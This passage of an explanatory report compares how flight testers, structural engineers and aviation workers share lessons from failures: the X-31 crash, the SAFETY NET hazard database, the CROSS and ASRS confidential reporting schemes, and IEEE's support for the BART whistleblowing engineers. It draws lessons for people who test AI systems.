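Huete's talk concerned NASA's loss of an X-31 research aircraft in January 1995. Engineers had replaced its airspeed probe with a type more prone to icing. They had not connected a heater because the rules forbade flying in icy conditions. On an unusually humid day, the pilot switched the heater on and told the control room. People there knew it was not connected but discussed this for more than two minutes before telling him, and then said only that it "may not be hooked up". The pilot also read out an airspeed at least 60 knots too high, and nobody grasped what it meant. A second pilot, flying alongside, could have compared readings but could not hear him. The X-31 went out of control and its pilot ejected. A backup setting in the flight controls would have let him land safely.

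Much of this comes from a NASA video in which members of the X-31 team describe their own mistakes. Huete played it after a training film that Edwards had made two or three years before the crash. In the film, an engineer sees an erratic engine reading but fears an angry response and says nothing until the engine fails. Huete believes that NASA could have prevented the loss by adopting the training, but the film's striking resemblance to the crash does not establish this. One listener objected that most organisations now teach this material every year and still have such accidents. Huete replied that slides were useless and that teams had to practise in a simulator. Another listener pointed out that tests nearly always go well, so a junior engineer who objects will usually turn out to have been wrong.

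A NASA employee in the audience thanked Huete for the talk. He said that the people in the video were among the most respected in the business, and that NASA had been showing it to test teams preparing to fly a new experimental aircraft, the X-59.

The most direct claim that the workshops save lives comes from Hussey. Weeks after attending a workshop, an Australian test pilot ran into a pilot-induced oscillation, in which a pilot's corrections make an aircraft's swings worse. A lesson from the workshop "flashed through his mind" and he recovered. The story is plausible, but it is weak evidence. The committee's chairman told it without identifying the lesson, and a trained test pilot might have recovered anyway. Pilots who attended a workshop and still crashed would not appear in such stories. Comparing accident rates between organisations that attend and those that don't would give better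 evidence, but test accidents are rare and the most careful organisations are probably the keenest to attend.

### A shared database that stopped growing

Before a risky flight, testers write a test hazard analysis, which sets out what could go wrong, why, and what precautions they will take. NASA and the FAA put a collection of these online so that a team planning a stall test, for example, could see the hazards other teams had identified. Officials expected the collection to become one of the most significant contributions to aviation safety since the hazard analysis itself.

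Instead, the interface for new entries broke, and nobody added any to the database for years. In 2023 the committee's newsletter suggested the database to makers of electric aircraft, who were facing hazards new to everyone in their companies. In 2026 Rogerson doubted that it held anything about electric aircraft.

The database, which the FAA funded and NASA hosted, went offline in late 2024. Its software was too old to meet the government's cybersecurity requirements and nearly impossible to upgrade. Testers lost access to their colleagues' warnings for about a year and a half.

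The committee obtained a copy of the old entries through the FAA and built a replacement around a large language model. A volunteer, Ryan Bowers, had already made a similar tool for searching the committee's papers and talks. The committee began paying him as a contractor once the work became too much to ask of a volunteer, and he had a test version of the new database running within two months. The database went online after the May 2026 workshop under the name SAFETY NET, according to the Flight Test Safety Committee's *SAFETY NET THA tool is online*.

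The model searches only the stored analyses. It returns each one exactly as written, with a note on why it might be relevant, and may not merge analyses or write new ones. Rogerson justified these limits on the grounds that a subtle error in a machine-written analysis could be dangerous and that testers ought to do their own thinking. The committee also set the tool to search broadly, since a tester can discard an irrelevant result more easily than think of a missing hazard.

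Rogerson estimated that the search tool found 90 to 95 percent of the relevant analyses in trials, and he had seen it return an irrelevant one only once. That is good for a search tool, but a team that relied on it alone would miss up to one relevant analysis in ten. Rogerson put the running costs at about $350 a month at the high end.

New analyses are harder to add to SAFETY NET than the old ones, which were all it held at launch. The Flight Test Safety Committee plans to accept and de-identify new ones next, and it wants to make submission almost effortless. De-identification should be easier for a hazard analysis than for an accident report, because many companies test stalls and take-offs in similar ways. It will be harder for unusual aircraft, whose analyses would also be the most valuable. For now, the committee's *Guidelines for Use* warn that the search tool holds nothing confidential,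 classified or specific to a programme.

AI testers could copy this design cheaply by keeping a shared file of how tests have gone wrong and what precautions testers took. They would do well to pay someone to collect new entries, and to keep a copy outside any government agency or company that might have to shut the file down.

### Which of these conditions AI testers share

Physical danger is the most obvious reason for flight testers' candour. Huff described the dead at Roswell as friends and colleagues, and many of his listeners flew similar tests themselves. A pilot who withholds a warning may lose a colleague who needed it. AI testers work at desks, and when AISI's and Anthropic's tests went wrong in 2026, strangers bore the consequences. Some AI testers fear that advanced AI could kill everyone, themselves included, but that danger is less immediate than the next flight, and one more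 frank talk does less to reduce it.

AI testers need one another's knowledge at least as much as flight testers do. Labs hire the same outside firms, so a fault that one client finds may also affect another. Irregular, for example, was involved in failed tests of both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. AI labs also have no generation of veterans to consult, whereas Hussey's start-ups could ask people at Boeing.

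The people who test frontier models for dangerous abilities are probably still few enough to know one another, or at least one another's work, which would help a speaker judge the audience. But exclusion would be a weaker sanction than it is in flight testing, because AI researchers have plenty of other conferences and can publish quickly online. Careers in the field have also been short so far, while flight testers can expect to meet the same colleagues for decades and remember who behaved badly.

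Testers can gain reputation for candour as well as lose it for leaking. The flight testers give awards at their annual dinner, including one for the best paper, and a speaker who analyses a mistake well can earn more respect. AI testers already get credit for clever tests. A society could also give credit for careful accounts of botched tests, and a prize for them would cost it almost nothing.

Flight testing also has outside investigators. A company can't hide a crashed aircraft, and the NTSB will usually publish an account whether or not the company gives a talk. The company therefore has less to lose by speaking, and it gains some credit for helping others. No outside investigator examines an AI test failure that affects nobody outside the lab. Such a failure is more like the reversed tail rotor, which an audience heard about only because the manufacturer and the Marine Corps both gave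 permission.

Speakers at these workshops appear under their own names, usually alongside their employer's. This works for people whose employers want the lesson shared, or at least don't mind. A tester whose manager refuses permission can't give a talk and would need something like a confidential written report.

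## Confidential reporting schemes for engineers

British engineers who can't discuss a failure publicly can report it to CROSS, a confidential scheme that the Institution of Civil Engineers (ICE) and the Institution of Structural Engineers (IStructE) founded in 2005. IStructE invites reports from anyone in the buildings and civil engineering industry. A report may describe a collapse, a near miss or a concern about a design, and the event need not be recent.

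### From submission to publication

Reporters give CROSS their names and contact details so that it can verify their accounts and ask questions. At the scheme's American branch, only two directors handle the original reports, and the person who receives a report removes identifying details, including the names of products and projects (Soane, 2020, *CROSS*).

The edited text goes to a panel of volunteer experts, who comment on what went wrong and how engineers could have avoided it. After a legal review, CROSS asks the reporter to approve the text before publication. This check is valuable because reporters know better than editors which details their colleagues would recognise.

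A published report opens with a short summary and a list of lessons, followed by the account and the panel's comments. In *What we're learning from CROSS*, Livesey (2025) describes a home whose walls did not line up between floors, so a concrete slab had to carry the upper ones. To save time, the designer entered the brick walls into the software as thin concrete walls, which the program treated as stiff beams, and it underestimated how much steel the slab needed as a result. The builders put in less than half the required amount, and the slab cracked. Nobody had checked the model or done a basic hand calculation. A designer can apply this lesson without knowing where the home is, although Marten wanted place names in boiler records.

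CROSS does not investigate and cannot intervene in a dangerous project. IStructE tells anyone with an urgent concern to raise it with the firm first and, if that fails, with a regulator, though the report may not be confidential. The Hazards Forum's *Engineered Systems Special Interest Group* (2025) records that CROSS is not a whistleblowing platform and redirects whistleblowers to regulators. CROSS therefore offers little help when speaking up is riskiest, such as when an engineer's manager is ignoring a cracked beam.

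When several reports raise the same concern, or a public accident reveals one, CROSS may issue a safety alert. According to Livesey's *Safety reports stress need for cultural change* (2023), it published one on balconies in February 2022, after receiving numerous reports about them since 2005. Livesey's *Safety Report Examples* describes one balcony report, which concerned resin bolts fixed into brickwork only 100 millimetres wide. The design ignored the tension in the bolts, and the same fault affected several units.

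### History, ownership and money

CROSS grew out of the Standing Committee on Structural Safety (SCOSS), which dates from 1976. The committee learned about failures from public sources such as technical journals and court cases, and its members realised they were not hearing about many events. According to Hansford of ICE, readers of the magazine *New Civil Engineer* overwhelmingly supported an anonymised scheme in 1998, modelled on CHIRP, which served British aviation. CROSS began seven years later as a six-month trial, and in IStructE's *A milestone for CROSS* Soane recalls having no idea whether it would succeed.

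The committee and the scheme adopted a joint name in 2012. Designing Buildings' *Collaborative Reporting for Safer Structures UK* dates the Australian branch to 2018 and the American one to 2019. The first American newsletter contained five reports, according to ENR's *CROSS-US Calls for Input on Keeping Structures Safe During Pauses*.

In Britain, the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017 led to a government review by Judith Hackitt, who recommended extending CROSS. The government paid for the expansion, and the scheme relaunched in 2021 to cover fire safety as well. Its initials, which had stood for Confidential Reporting on Structural Safety, now stand for Collaborative Reporting for Safer Structures.

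The two founding institutions hold equal stakes in the company that runs CROSS, according to ICE's *Help CROSS to create a safer built environment*. They once funded it jointly with the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. By June 2025, the Hazards Forum listed HSE and the Building Safety Regulator as the funders and put the running cost at £750,000 a year.

CROSS published just over 1,000 reports in its first twenty years, or about 50 a year. The rate seems to have changed little after the relaunch, since slightly more than 100 arrived in the following two years. At that rate, the scheme costs very roughly £15,000 per report, although the money also pays for alerts, newsletters and a database.

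### A report on school roofs

Report 908 concerned reinforced autoclaved aerated concrete (RAAC), a light, bubbly material that builders used for roof planks from the 1950s to the 1990s. Water can corrode the steel inside, and the planks can then fail without warning. IStructE acknowledges that SCOSS had raised concerns about RAAC in the 1990s. In July 2018 the roof of a primary school in Kent collapsed, and in May 2019 SCOSS issued an alert recommending that all planks installed before 1980 be replaced.

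IStructE's *Confidential Reporting on Structural Safety newsletter 58* reproduces an account that a structural engineer sent to CROSS after reading the alert. In 2017, a year before the Kent collapse, the engineer had investigated a similar collapse at another school, where the classroom was empty at the time. Alterations had left the planks with too little support at their ends, and blocked gutters had let rainwater build up on the roof during a storm. In 2019 the engineer had inspected a second school, where leaks had rusted the steel. The engineer warned that many schools did not know they had RAAC roofs.

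The panel thought the matter urgent enough to publish the report before the newsletter came out. Several other engineers had also responded to the alert, and together their reports suggested that public buildings contained large areas of unidentified RAAC. The panel advised engineers to check large flat roofs from the 1960s to the 1980s. An interest group began to monitor the problem and recommend research.

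The government moved slowly. Its property office circulated the replacement advice in November 2019, but Schools Week reported that later guidance for schools seeking repair grants said "not all RAAC is dangerous". The Department for Education did not send a questionnaire about RAAC until March 2022, according to the House of Commons Education Committee's *Foundations of Learning* (2026). The questionnaire addressed the gap in knowledge the engineer had described, though the committee does not connect the two.

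In summer 2023, RAAC panels collapsed in two schools and a commercial building. Officials would have rated these panels non-critical based on their appearance, so the department could no longer rely on its ratings. On 31 August, days before term began, it told schools to vacate every space with RAAC unless they had safeguards in place. It eventually confirmed RAAC at 234 schools and colleges, about 1 percent of the total.

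Report 908 gave engineers a specific failure mechanism and a reason to look for it. It probably did little to bring about the closures, which followed new collapses four years after the alert. The report also came late. If the engineer had reported the 2017 collapse at once, CROSS might have been able to warn schools before the Kent roof fell.

### NASA's system for aviation

CROSS took its methods from the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA runs for aviation workers. On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance, descended too early and hit a mountaintop in Virginia, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline had warned its own pilots but, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), had no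 system for passing details to pilots at other airlines.

The FAA started a reporting programme in April 1975 and promised to waive some penalties for those who used it. People in aviation still distrusted a programme run by the agency that could punish them, according to *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, a NASA paper. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which had no enforcement power over pilots, to receive the reports instead. The resulting programme, the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), opened in April 1976.

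Each report form has a strip with the reporter's name and contact details. NASA's staff first check whether the report describes a crime or an accident. If it does, they pass it on with the name attached. Reports of crimes go to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents go to the FAA and the accident investigators. For other reports, the staff can call the reporter with questions before they date-stamp the strip and send it back. NASA keeps no copy of the strip, so it could not reveal the name later even if someone demanded it. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) states that NASA has never breached confidentiality.

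A federal rule bars the FAA from using these reports in enforcement, again except for crimes and accidents. But the FAA may learn of a violation in another way, for example from an air traffic controller. The reporter can then produce the stamped strip, and the FAA will not impose a fine or suspend a licence if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime or accident, and did not reveal a lack of qualification or competence.
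- The FAA had not found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The person sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they became aware of it or should have.

This immunity is only partial. The FAA can still record a violation, which would presumably rule out a second waiver for five years, and the waiver does not bind employers. It can still matter a good deal to an honest pilot. Gabriel Accascina, who flew privately in California, once entered restricted airspace after another radio call blocked part of a controller's instruction. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom*, Accascina credits ASRS with offering "a credible place to tell the truth", and faults a Linux Foundation proposal for a similar AI scheme because it lacks a public intermediary like NASA.

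ASRS now usually receives more than 10,000 reports a month, but fewer people choose to write to NASA than that total suggests. NASA's *Supporting Statement* from 2025 estimated about 126,000 reports a year, of which airlines would forward 107,100 from their own schemes and individuals would send only about 18,900 directly. Forwarding is still useful because a company that keeps its reports to itself may suppress embarrassing ones, as another NASA paper, *Case for Confidential Incident Reporting*, warns. Forwarding also gets lessons to pilots at other airlines, which did not happen in 1974.

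NASA publishes a selection of de-identified reports in a searchable database and discusses others in a free monthly bulletin, *CALLBACK*, which gets more than 1.5 million reads a year. When a report points to a fixable hazard, such as a confusing airport sign, NASA alerts the organisation responsible. It sent 36 alerts in February 2026 and has sent more than 8,150 since the system began.

### How the two schemes compare

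| | CROSS | ASRS |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | A company owned by two engineering societies | NASA |
| Main source of money | Safety regulators | The FAA |
| Immunity for reporters | None | No fine or suspension, on four conditions |
| Power to order a repair | None | None |
| Reports a year | About 50 | About 126,000 |
| Yearly cost | £750,000 | About $3 million |

Excluding the reports that airlines forward, ASRS receives nearly 400 times as many reports as CROSS. Immunity probably explains part of the gap. A pilot who has strayed off course has a selfish reason to write to NASA within ten days, whereas an engineer who writes to CROSS gets only the satisfaction of helping others. But the FAA thinks reporting for self-protection is becoming the exception as people gain confidence in the system. Aviation also generates far more events to report, because a crew may fly several times a day,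 while a building can take years to complete.

The schemes also handle reports differently. NASA spends about $24 on each report, and most are never published. CROSS spends hundreds of times more per report, but experts comment on each one it publishes. With 50 reports a year, it can give them that attention and probably needs to, since a single report may be the only evidence of a problem.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System and Collaborative Reporting for Safer Structures (CROSS) both depend on money from a regulator. This does not seem to have deterred people in aviation from reporting, who were willing to let the FAA pay for the system as long as the agency never saw their names. CROSS has a similar separation from its funders, but it has no penalties to waive and so can't offer immunity of its own.

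AI testers would also gain little from a waiver like the FAA's, because they seldom have a licence to lose and their employers are a greater threat. A closer precedent is the Confidential Close Call Reporting System, which NASA runs for American railroads. Each participating railroad signs an agreement with the Federal Railroad Administration, and NASA says the system protects people who report from action by their employers as well as from fines. Frontier labs would have to sign a similar agreement to give AI testers the same protection.

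### Causes but not rates

Voluntary reports can explain why something went wrong, but they can't establish how often it happens, because the number of reports depends on both the number of events and the share that people report. If reports of a certain fault rise from 100 to 150 a year, the fault may have become 50 percent more common. Or it may have occurred 500 times in both years, while the share that people reported rose from 20 to 30 percent.

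The number of reports an aviation scheme receives is a poor measure of safety, because either a rise or a fall can reasonably be interpreted as good news. NASA called a surge to over 100,000 reports in 2023 a sign of a healthy safety culture, according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*. When a scheme for charter operators recorded a decline in 2025, its organisers suggested that flying might have become safer, or that fewer employees were taking part. AIN (2025) thought the second explanation more likely because NASA was still receiving plenty of reports.

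Some groups report more than others. In February 2026, airline and air taxi pilots sent NASA 4,695 reports and mechanics sent 260. Mechanics may be less used to reporting, so their lower count doesn't mean that maintenance causes few problems. According to the FAA, whether someone files depends partly on whether they know about the scheme, how motivated they are and how serious the event seems.

Soane, who then directed CROSS, warned that its statistics might not represent the construction industry, but was too optimistic in expecting them to become more representative as reports accumulated. More reports reduce the effect of chance, but if contractors report less readily than designers, a thousand reports will be skewed in much the same way as a hundred. The same problem affects the charter operators' claim, in ACSF (2026), that trends in their top two categories are statistically reliable.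 These categories, altitude deviations and traffic coming too close, made up a steady 32 percent or so of reports over three years, but pilots may be especially likely to report them because controllers can see both on radar. ACSF does acknowledge that the data can direct attention to risks but can't measure how much those risks have changed.

In a statement quoted by doc.surf, NASA claims only that the ASRS database gives a lower bound on how often events occur. A lower bound can be useful. If 40 crews report the same confusing runway marking, the airport should repaint it, whether the marking has confused 50 crews or 5,000.

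To measure rates, NASA tried a telephone survey of pilots. *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009), the National Academies' review of the survey, explains that statistically valid conclusions about a whole population require probability sampling, in which chance decides who takes part. But random selection doesn't help much if people can't remember the answers. The review found that many answers were implausibly large and that pilots had apparently rounded their flying hours. According to General Aviation News (2009), long questions with vague phrases made the problem worse.

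Accounts of causes need checking too. The FAA notes that flight recorders often show that even senior pilots have misjudged how far an aircraft dropped in turbulence. AI testers have an advantage because their tests produce logs. AISI could give a failure rate for its exercise because it had a record of every run. An engineer could explain in a confidential report how such a failure happened, and the logs could show how often it occurred, if the lab was willing to share them.

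### Whether such schemes prevent accidents

NASA calls the number of accidents ASRS has prevented "unknowable". It says the system contributed considerably to the 1981 sterile cockpit rule, which restricts distractions during critical parts of a flight, and played a part in the origins of equipment that warns pilots of possible collisions. These changes very probably saved lives, but the FAA, airlines and manufacturers also worked on them, and no one can say how much later they would have come without the reports.

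The best figures come from the railroads. According to Safety+Health's *'Close call' reporting system improves safety for railroads*, derailments fell by about 15 percent over time at one of the first four railroads to try the close-call system, and all nine measures of safety culture in the study improved. The researchers concluded that every railroad should adopt the system.

That recommendation goes well beyond the evidence. Better track, lighter traffic or a new manager could also reduce derailments at one railroad, and companies that volunteer for a safety trial may already be improving. The study also came from the federal agency that sponsors the system. A stronger test would introduce the scheme at different sites at different times and check whether derailments fell after each introduction.

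The railroads' system also does more than CROSS or ASRS. NASA questions the worker and removes identifying details, then sends the report to a peer review team, which looks for root causes and proposes a fix. The Federal Railroad Administration says the results of any fix are then tracked. CROSS publishes a lesson but relies on others to act on it. If derailments did fall because of the railroads' scheme, the repairs may have contributed more than the confidentiality. The agency's latest evaluation, *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration* (2026), concentrates on how one large railroad set up its pilot, so it does not settle which contributed more.

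The evidence for CROSS is even weaker. Livesey, who manages the scheme, says short-term change is hard to measure and points to a 40 percent rise in newsletter subscribers after the relaunch. That shows interest in the scheme, but not whether buildings have become safer.

### Compulsory reports on tall buildings

After the Grenfell Tower fire, Parliament decided that voluntary reports were not enough for the buildings where a failure could kill the most people. The Building Safety Act 2022 introduced compulsory reporting for higher-risk buildings in England. A higher-risk building is at least 18 metres or seven storeys high and is a hospital, a care home or a building with two or more homes. Soane's slides cite a 2019 estimate that the new regime would cover more than 11,000 high-rise residential buildings.

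The duty falls on the lead designer and lead contractor during building work, and afterwards on those responsible for the occupied building. The official guidance *Submitting mandatory occurrence notices and reports* requires them to report structural or fire dangers that could kill or seriously injure a significant number of people. They must notify the Building Safety Regulator as soon as they can and send a full report within ten days. The rule covers risks as well as events, so a dangerous near miss counts. Failing to report without a reasonable excuse is an offence. Reporters must give their names and the building's address, and the regulator may charge for an investigation.

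The same law requires the regulator to appoint an independent operator for a voluntary scheme. CROSS filled that role on an interim basis from April 2023, and in July 2025 it was appointed until at least 2028, as IStructE's *CROSS-UK named as the official Voluntary Occurrence Reporting System for building safety* (2025) reports. The Building Safety Regulator was then part of HSE but has since become a separate body. CROSS also accepts reports from Scotland and Wales. In June 2026 the Welsh Government (2026) published guidance on its own compulsory system, under which reports usually go to the local authority.

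In principle, compulsory and confidential reporting complement each other. The regulator needs a name and an address to get a dangerous building repaired, but CROSS needs neither. CROSS can also take concerns that the compulsory rules do not cover, such as a minor one about a tower or a serious one about a school, and it can publish a lesson while the regulator is still considering a prosecution. The Hazards Forum notes that HSE uses CROSS to share lessons without compromising legal proceedings.

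Under compulsory reporting, the regulator can ask why an owner of fifty towers has never reported anything, which CROSS can't do. Owners must register occupied high-rise residential buildings, so the regulator knows roughly how many there are. But compulsory reporting still depends on the judgement of the people in charge. If a junior engineer finds a defect and the lead designer decides it isn't serious enough to report, the engineer can write to CROSS, but CROSS won't get the building fixed. For that, the engineer would have to go to the regulator and perhaps give their name.

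Mandatory reporting could also displace some voluntary reports. A company that has sent the regulator a full account may see no reason to write another, and its lawyers may advise against it while an investigation is possible. The new law has not closed CROSS, which published a report in July 2026 raising concerns about how resin anchors perform in fires (CROSS, 2026). Comparing the number of CROSS reports about tall buildings before and after the duty began would give some indication of displacement, although a fall could also mean that the buildings had become safer.

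## What a society can do for or against its members

A confidential scheme does little for an engineer whose employer already knows who complained. A society can still give ethical support, which can be advice, an investigation, money or legal argument for a member in trouble for following its code of ethics. The best-known attempt came after Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART) dismissed three engineers.

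### Three engineers at BART

Westinghouse was supplying the control system that would run BART's trains automatically at up to 80 miles an hour. Holger Hjortsvang, an experienced systems engineer at BART, worried that no systems engineering group was overseeing the work. He and Max Blankenzee, a young programmer analyst, told their managers so in person and in writing. Their managers answered, "don't make trouble". Robert Bruder, an electrical engineer who monitored the contractors' installation and testing, reported sloppy work, and his managers ignored him too. These details come from *Bay Area Rapid Transit Case* by Stephen Unger, a computer scientist at Columbia University. Unger later led the campaign to support the three engineers, so he was not neutral.

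In November 1971 the three confidentially told Daniel Helix, a member of BART's board, about their concerns and gave him written material. Helix raised the matter at a board meeting in February without naming them, and the board rejected it by a large majority. Managers soon worked out who had supplied the material. In March 1972 they fired all three, without written reasons or a right of appeal. Unger reports signs that the managers also obstructed their search for new jobs. Few managers in that position would have welcomed a redesign. By the time BART opened that September, it was more than 50 percent over budget and nearly three years late, according to *BART開発問題と IEEE*, a teaching case from the Japanese engineering society IEICE.

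On 2 October, three weeks after BART began carrying passengers, a short circuit in a transistor corrupted a speed command. A train approaching Fremont station accelerated when it should have slowed, ran past the platform and crashed. A few people were injured, but nobody died. The engineers had complained about poor oversight and testing rather than this fault, but a well-designed control system should not let one failed component make a train accelerate. A panel of three distinguished engineers, commissioned by the California State Senate, later found the engineering of the control system substandard.

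### A split among California's engineers

Before the board meeting, Bruder, who held an engineering licence, had phoned William Jones, president of the California Society of Professional Engineers. Jones asked two members of the society's Diablo chapter to look into the complaints, and they confirmed the main points. After the dismissals, Jones tried and failed to reach BART's general manager. A meeting with the chief engineer achieved nothing because BART refused to discuss the firings while legal action was possible. The society then sent the State Senate a report on poor engineering at BART. Senate staff agreed that the project was going badly but did nothing about the three engineers.

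In November 1972, a month after the crash, Jones and some other officers charged the Diablo chapter with unethical conduct under a rule in the society's code against criticising other engineers. The society's board dismissed the charge and commended the chapter for protecting the public, but by the end of the year the society had withdrawn from the affair. Unger gives pressure from members who worked for the large engineering firms building BART as the apparent reason. Such pressure would also explain why Jones turned against an inquiry he had requested himself.

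The same code had thus given some members a reason to investigate and others a reason to punish them for it. Rules against disparaging colleagues are useful because an unfounded accusation can ruin a career. But members can rarely report unsafe work without implying that someone did it badly, so a code with both duties has to establish which comes first.

### The argument IEEE made in court

The three engineers sued BART for $885,000. IEEE, the electrical engineers' society, became involved through its Committee on Social Implications of Technology, which published an article about their treatment in September 1973. In March 1974 the committee voted 16 to 0 for a resolution asking IEEE to create permanent ways to support engineers in such trouble and, in the meantime, to intervene on behalf of the three.

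IEEE's directors agreed to file a friend-of-the-court brief, a legal argument from someone who is not a party to the case. They wanted it to set out general principles rather than take the engineers' side directly. IEEE filed the brief in January 1975, nearly three years after the dismissals.

American employers can usually dismiss staff without giving a reason unless a contract or a law prevents it. IEEE's lawyers tried to find such a limit in the engineers' own contracts. IEEE Spectrum's *Key Milestones Missing From an Ethics Support Timeline on The Institute* sets out what they asked the court to rule:

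1. Evidence about professional ethics is relevant to the case, and the court should admit it.
2. An engineer has an obligation to protect public safety.
3. Every engineer's employment contract therefore contains, as a matter of law, an implied term that the engineer will protect the public.
4. An employer who dismisses an engineer wholly or largely for doing so breaks the contract.

The argument was ingenious because it would have bound an employer to a professional duty that was not in the written contract. Its third step was vulnerable because BART could have replied that it had never agreed to IEEE's code, and that a private society cannot write terms into other people's contracts. The engineers would then have needed to show that the duty came from public policy as well as from the code.

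The parties settled shortly afterwards, so no judge decided the point. Unger puts the settlement at a reported $75,000, while IEICE gives $75,000 for each engineer, so the three received either about 8 percent or about 25 percent of their claim. Another article by one of the campaigners, IEEE Spectrum's *IEEE Ethics*, credits the brief with producing the settlement, but the only evidence is that the settlement followed the brief. Engineering ethics textbooks instead say the three settled because they had at first denied to their managers that they were Helix's source, and their lawyer thought this would damage them in court.

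The engineers took one to two years to rebuild their careers. They said later that they could not have justified acting differently. According to Unger, lawyers have used the brief's ideas in other cases, sometimes to claim a civil wrong rather than a breach of contract, which allows a court to award punitive damages.

### Twenty years of ethical support

Most of what is publicly known about IEEE's later record comes from a group of its volunteers, led by the engineer Walter Elden and including Unger. They had helped create IEEE's ethical support, several lost committee posts when it ended, and they later campaigned to bring it back. IEEE's magazine published their account, and they quote the rules they object to. Their documents are therefore more trustworthy than their guesses about other people's motives, and their dates sometimes differ by a year or more.

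In 1977, IEEE's directors wanted procedures only for disciplining members who broke the code. The society's United States Activities Board wanted procedures for supporting members as well. They compromised in 1978 by creating a Member Conduct Committee to do both.

The committee's support was slow and formal, and an engineer who had lost a salary could easily wait half a year for an answer. Under IEEE's policy manual, a member had to send a notarised statement by traceable mail within two years of the incident. The committee then had 120 days to write a preliminary report. It needed a waiver from the member before it could contact outsiders or the employer. It also had to send the employer a letter saying that it did not intend to bargain over pay or conditions as a union would. If the committee found merit in the request, the board of directors decided what to do.

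Virginia Edgerton was the first to receive the new committee's support. She had filed a memorandum warning that a computer program she was responsible for might slow New York City's emergency police dispatch, and she lost her job. In 1977 she telephoned Elden, who put her in touch with Unger. The committee took up her case and the directors approved support in 1978 or 1979; the volunteers' accounts differ. Publicity is the main way a society can put pressure on an employer, and it has few others, but the Member Conduct Committee did not publicise its decision. It left that to the Committee on Social Implications of Technology.

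IEEE's support became more active in the mid-1990s. A new ethics committee persuaded IEEE to publish regular articles on ethics and to make members accept the code whenever they renewed. In August 1996 the committee opened a hotline where volunteers gave advice at no cost to IEEE. In *IEEE Engineering Ethics Cases*, Unger (1999) thought only a small percentage of members knew about the hotline. He also acknowledged that the volunteers had not carefully investigated most of the cases.

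One of the callers was Salvador Castro, who had found a design fault in his company's infant incubators. The company refused to fix it and fired him. A medical engineer among the volunteers met Castro and judged that his complaint had merit, and the directors voted to support him if his case reached the courts. According to an undated IEEE web page from some years later, the BART brief was still the only one the society had filed. It had approved several others, but those cases had not reached the right stage.

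Unger believed that a society could achieve most by stepping in early and quietly. He argued that employers find it harder to ignore an engineer once a large organisation has asked about the problem. That seems likely, and early intervention would also cost far less than a lawsuit. But IEEE hardly tested the idea. Elden (2015) points out in *An Input to the Task Force To Restore IEEE Ethics Advice* that in all three of its best-known cases, IEEE gave support only after the employer had fired the engineer.

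### Why IEEE stopped

IEEE's executive committee closed the hotline in 1997, after about a year. A task force it had appointed to review the matter recommended reopening the line, but the executive committee refused. Unger, who chaired the ethics committee, complained that he had to leave the room while IEEE's attorney gave his opinion, and that he was not allowed to see the task force's report. By the end of 1998 IEEE had also ended the regular ethics articles and removed several of the most active volunteers from its committees. A planned fund for members' legal costs never opened.

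In 1998 Martha Sloan, a former IEEE president who had chaired the Member Conduct Committee, proposed a gentler service that would have offered education, expert opinions and mediation. The directors never voted on her proposal. At a meeting that year another former president, Wally Read, argued that IEEE should stay out of ethical disputes between employees and employers. In 2005 the board added a sentence to the committee's operations manual barring the committee from involvement in "employee-employer disputes". When Elden asked a senior staff member whether this meant only the kind of disputes that unions handle, she replied that it also covered professional and ethical ones.

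The volunteers repeatedly asked IEEE to explain these decisions, and report that it never published a reason. That leaves several possible explanations.

Legal liability is the most plausible explanation for the decision. The Hydrolevel ruling had already made ASME liable for what its volunteers did in its name. A hotline volunteer who called a company's product dangerous after hearing only one side could have similarly exposed IEEE to a lawsuit. The attorney's part in the decision fits this explanation, although nobody has published what he advised. Careful investigation and insurance could have reduced the risk, at some expense.

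Tax status may also have mattered. An American charity risks its exemption if it serves private interests, and backing a member in a job dispute could look like union work. ETHW's *IEEE’s Concerned Ethics Volunteers CEV* reports that Charles Turner, a former chair of the combined ethics and conduct committee who joined the volunteers, always warned them to stay out of union matters. But IEEE had already addressed this risk through the letter disclaiming collective bargaining, and it stayed tax-exempt through two decades of offering support. Tax law could therefore justify limiting the committee's work, but hardly ending it.

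Elden suspects that the directors wanted to protect employers. In *IEEE's Engineers and Technologists Need Their Own Professional Society*, he also blames the society's business members for subjugating its engineers. Many senior IEEE members are managers, and the society's policy manual encouraged its American branch to work with industry on shared aims. This shows sympathy with employers, but not that any company asked IEEE to close the hotline.

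There was also a respectable argument for neutrality. Herbert Argintar replied to Unger in a 1999 letter to an IEEE magazine. IEICE summarises the opposing view as holding that IEEE is a learned society and should stay neutral, however much one sympathises with engineers in trouble. A society that takes sides may lose the trust of employers who send staff to its meetings and standards committees. Safety disputes also often involve disagreements about pay, personality or performance, which volunteers are badly placed to judge. But neutrality may leave an engineer with no help against an employer that usually has lawyers.

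### IEEE's rules in 2026

Elden, Larsen and colleagues (2017), in *Recommendations to the IEEE Ad Hoc Committee on Ethics Programs*, argued that the 2005 sentence was invalid because a committee's manual cannot override bylaws and policies that promise support. According to ETHW's profile of the volunteers, the directors restored both advice and support in November 2017, but IEEE's present rules and web pages show little evidence that they did.

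As of March 2022, IEEE's bylaws still allowed it to help engineers and scientists whose livelihood is at risk because they followed its code. It "may offer support", which can include a brief in court, and its directors can publish findings in the person's favour, but it has no duty to do either.

Anybody may file a misconduct complaint against a member, and the committee does not take requests to support a member who is the subject of one. This clause may mean only that the committee cannot defend members in its own disciplinary cases. If it applies more broadly, a manager could block support for an engineer by filing a complaint first.

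IEEE's reporting line is discouraging for members who want help with an employer. In its answers to common questions, IEEE tells them to "seek their own counsel or consult their employers". IEEE's *What to Know Before Submitting a Report* adds that IEEE gives no legal advice and does not examine matters involving members' employers. These pages concern complaints about IEEE's own affairs, so they don't formally repeal the bylaw. But they direct worried engineers back to the employer, who may be the source of the problem, and don't mention the procedure for requesting support.

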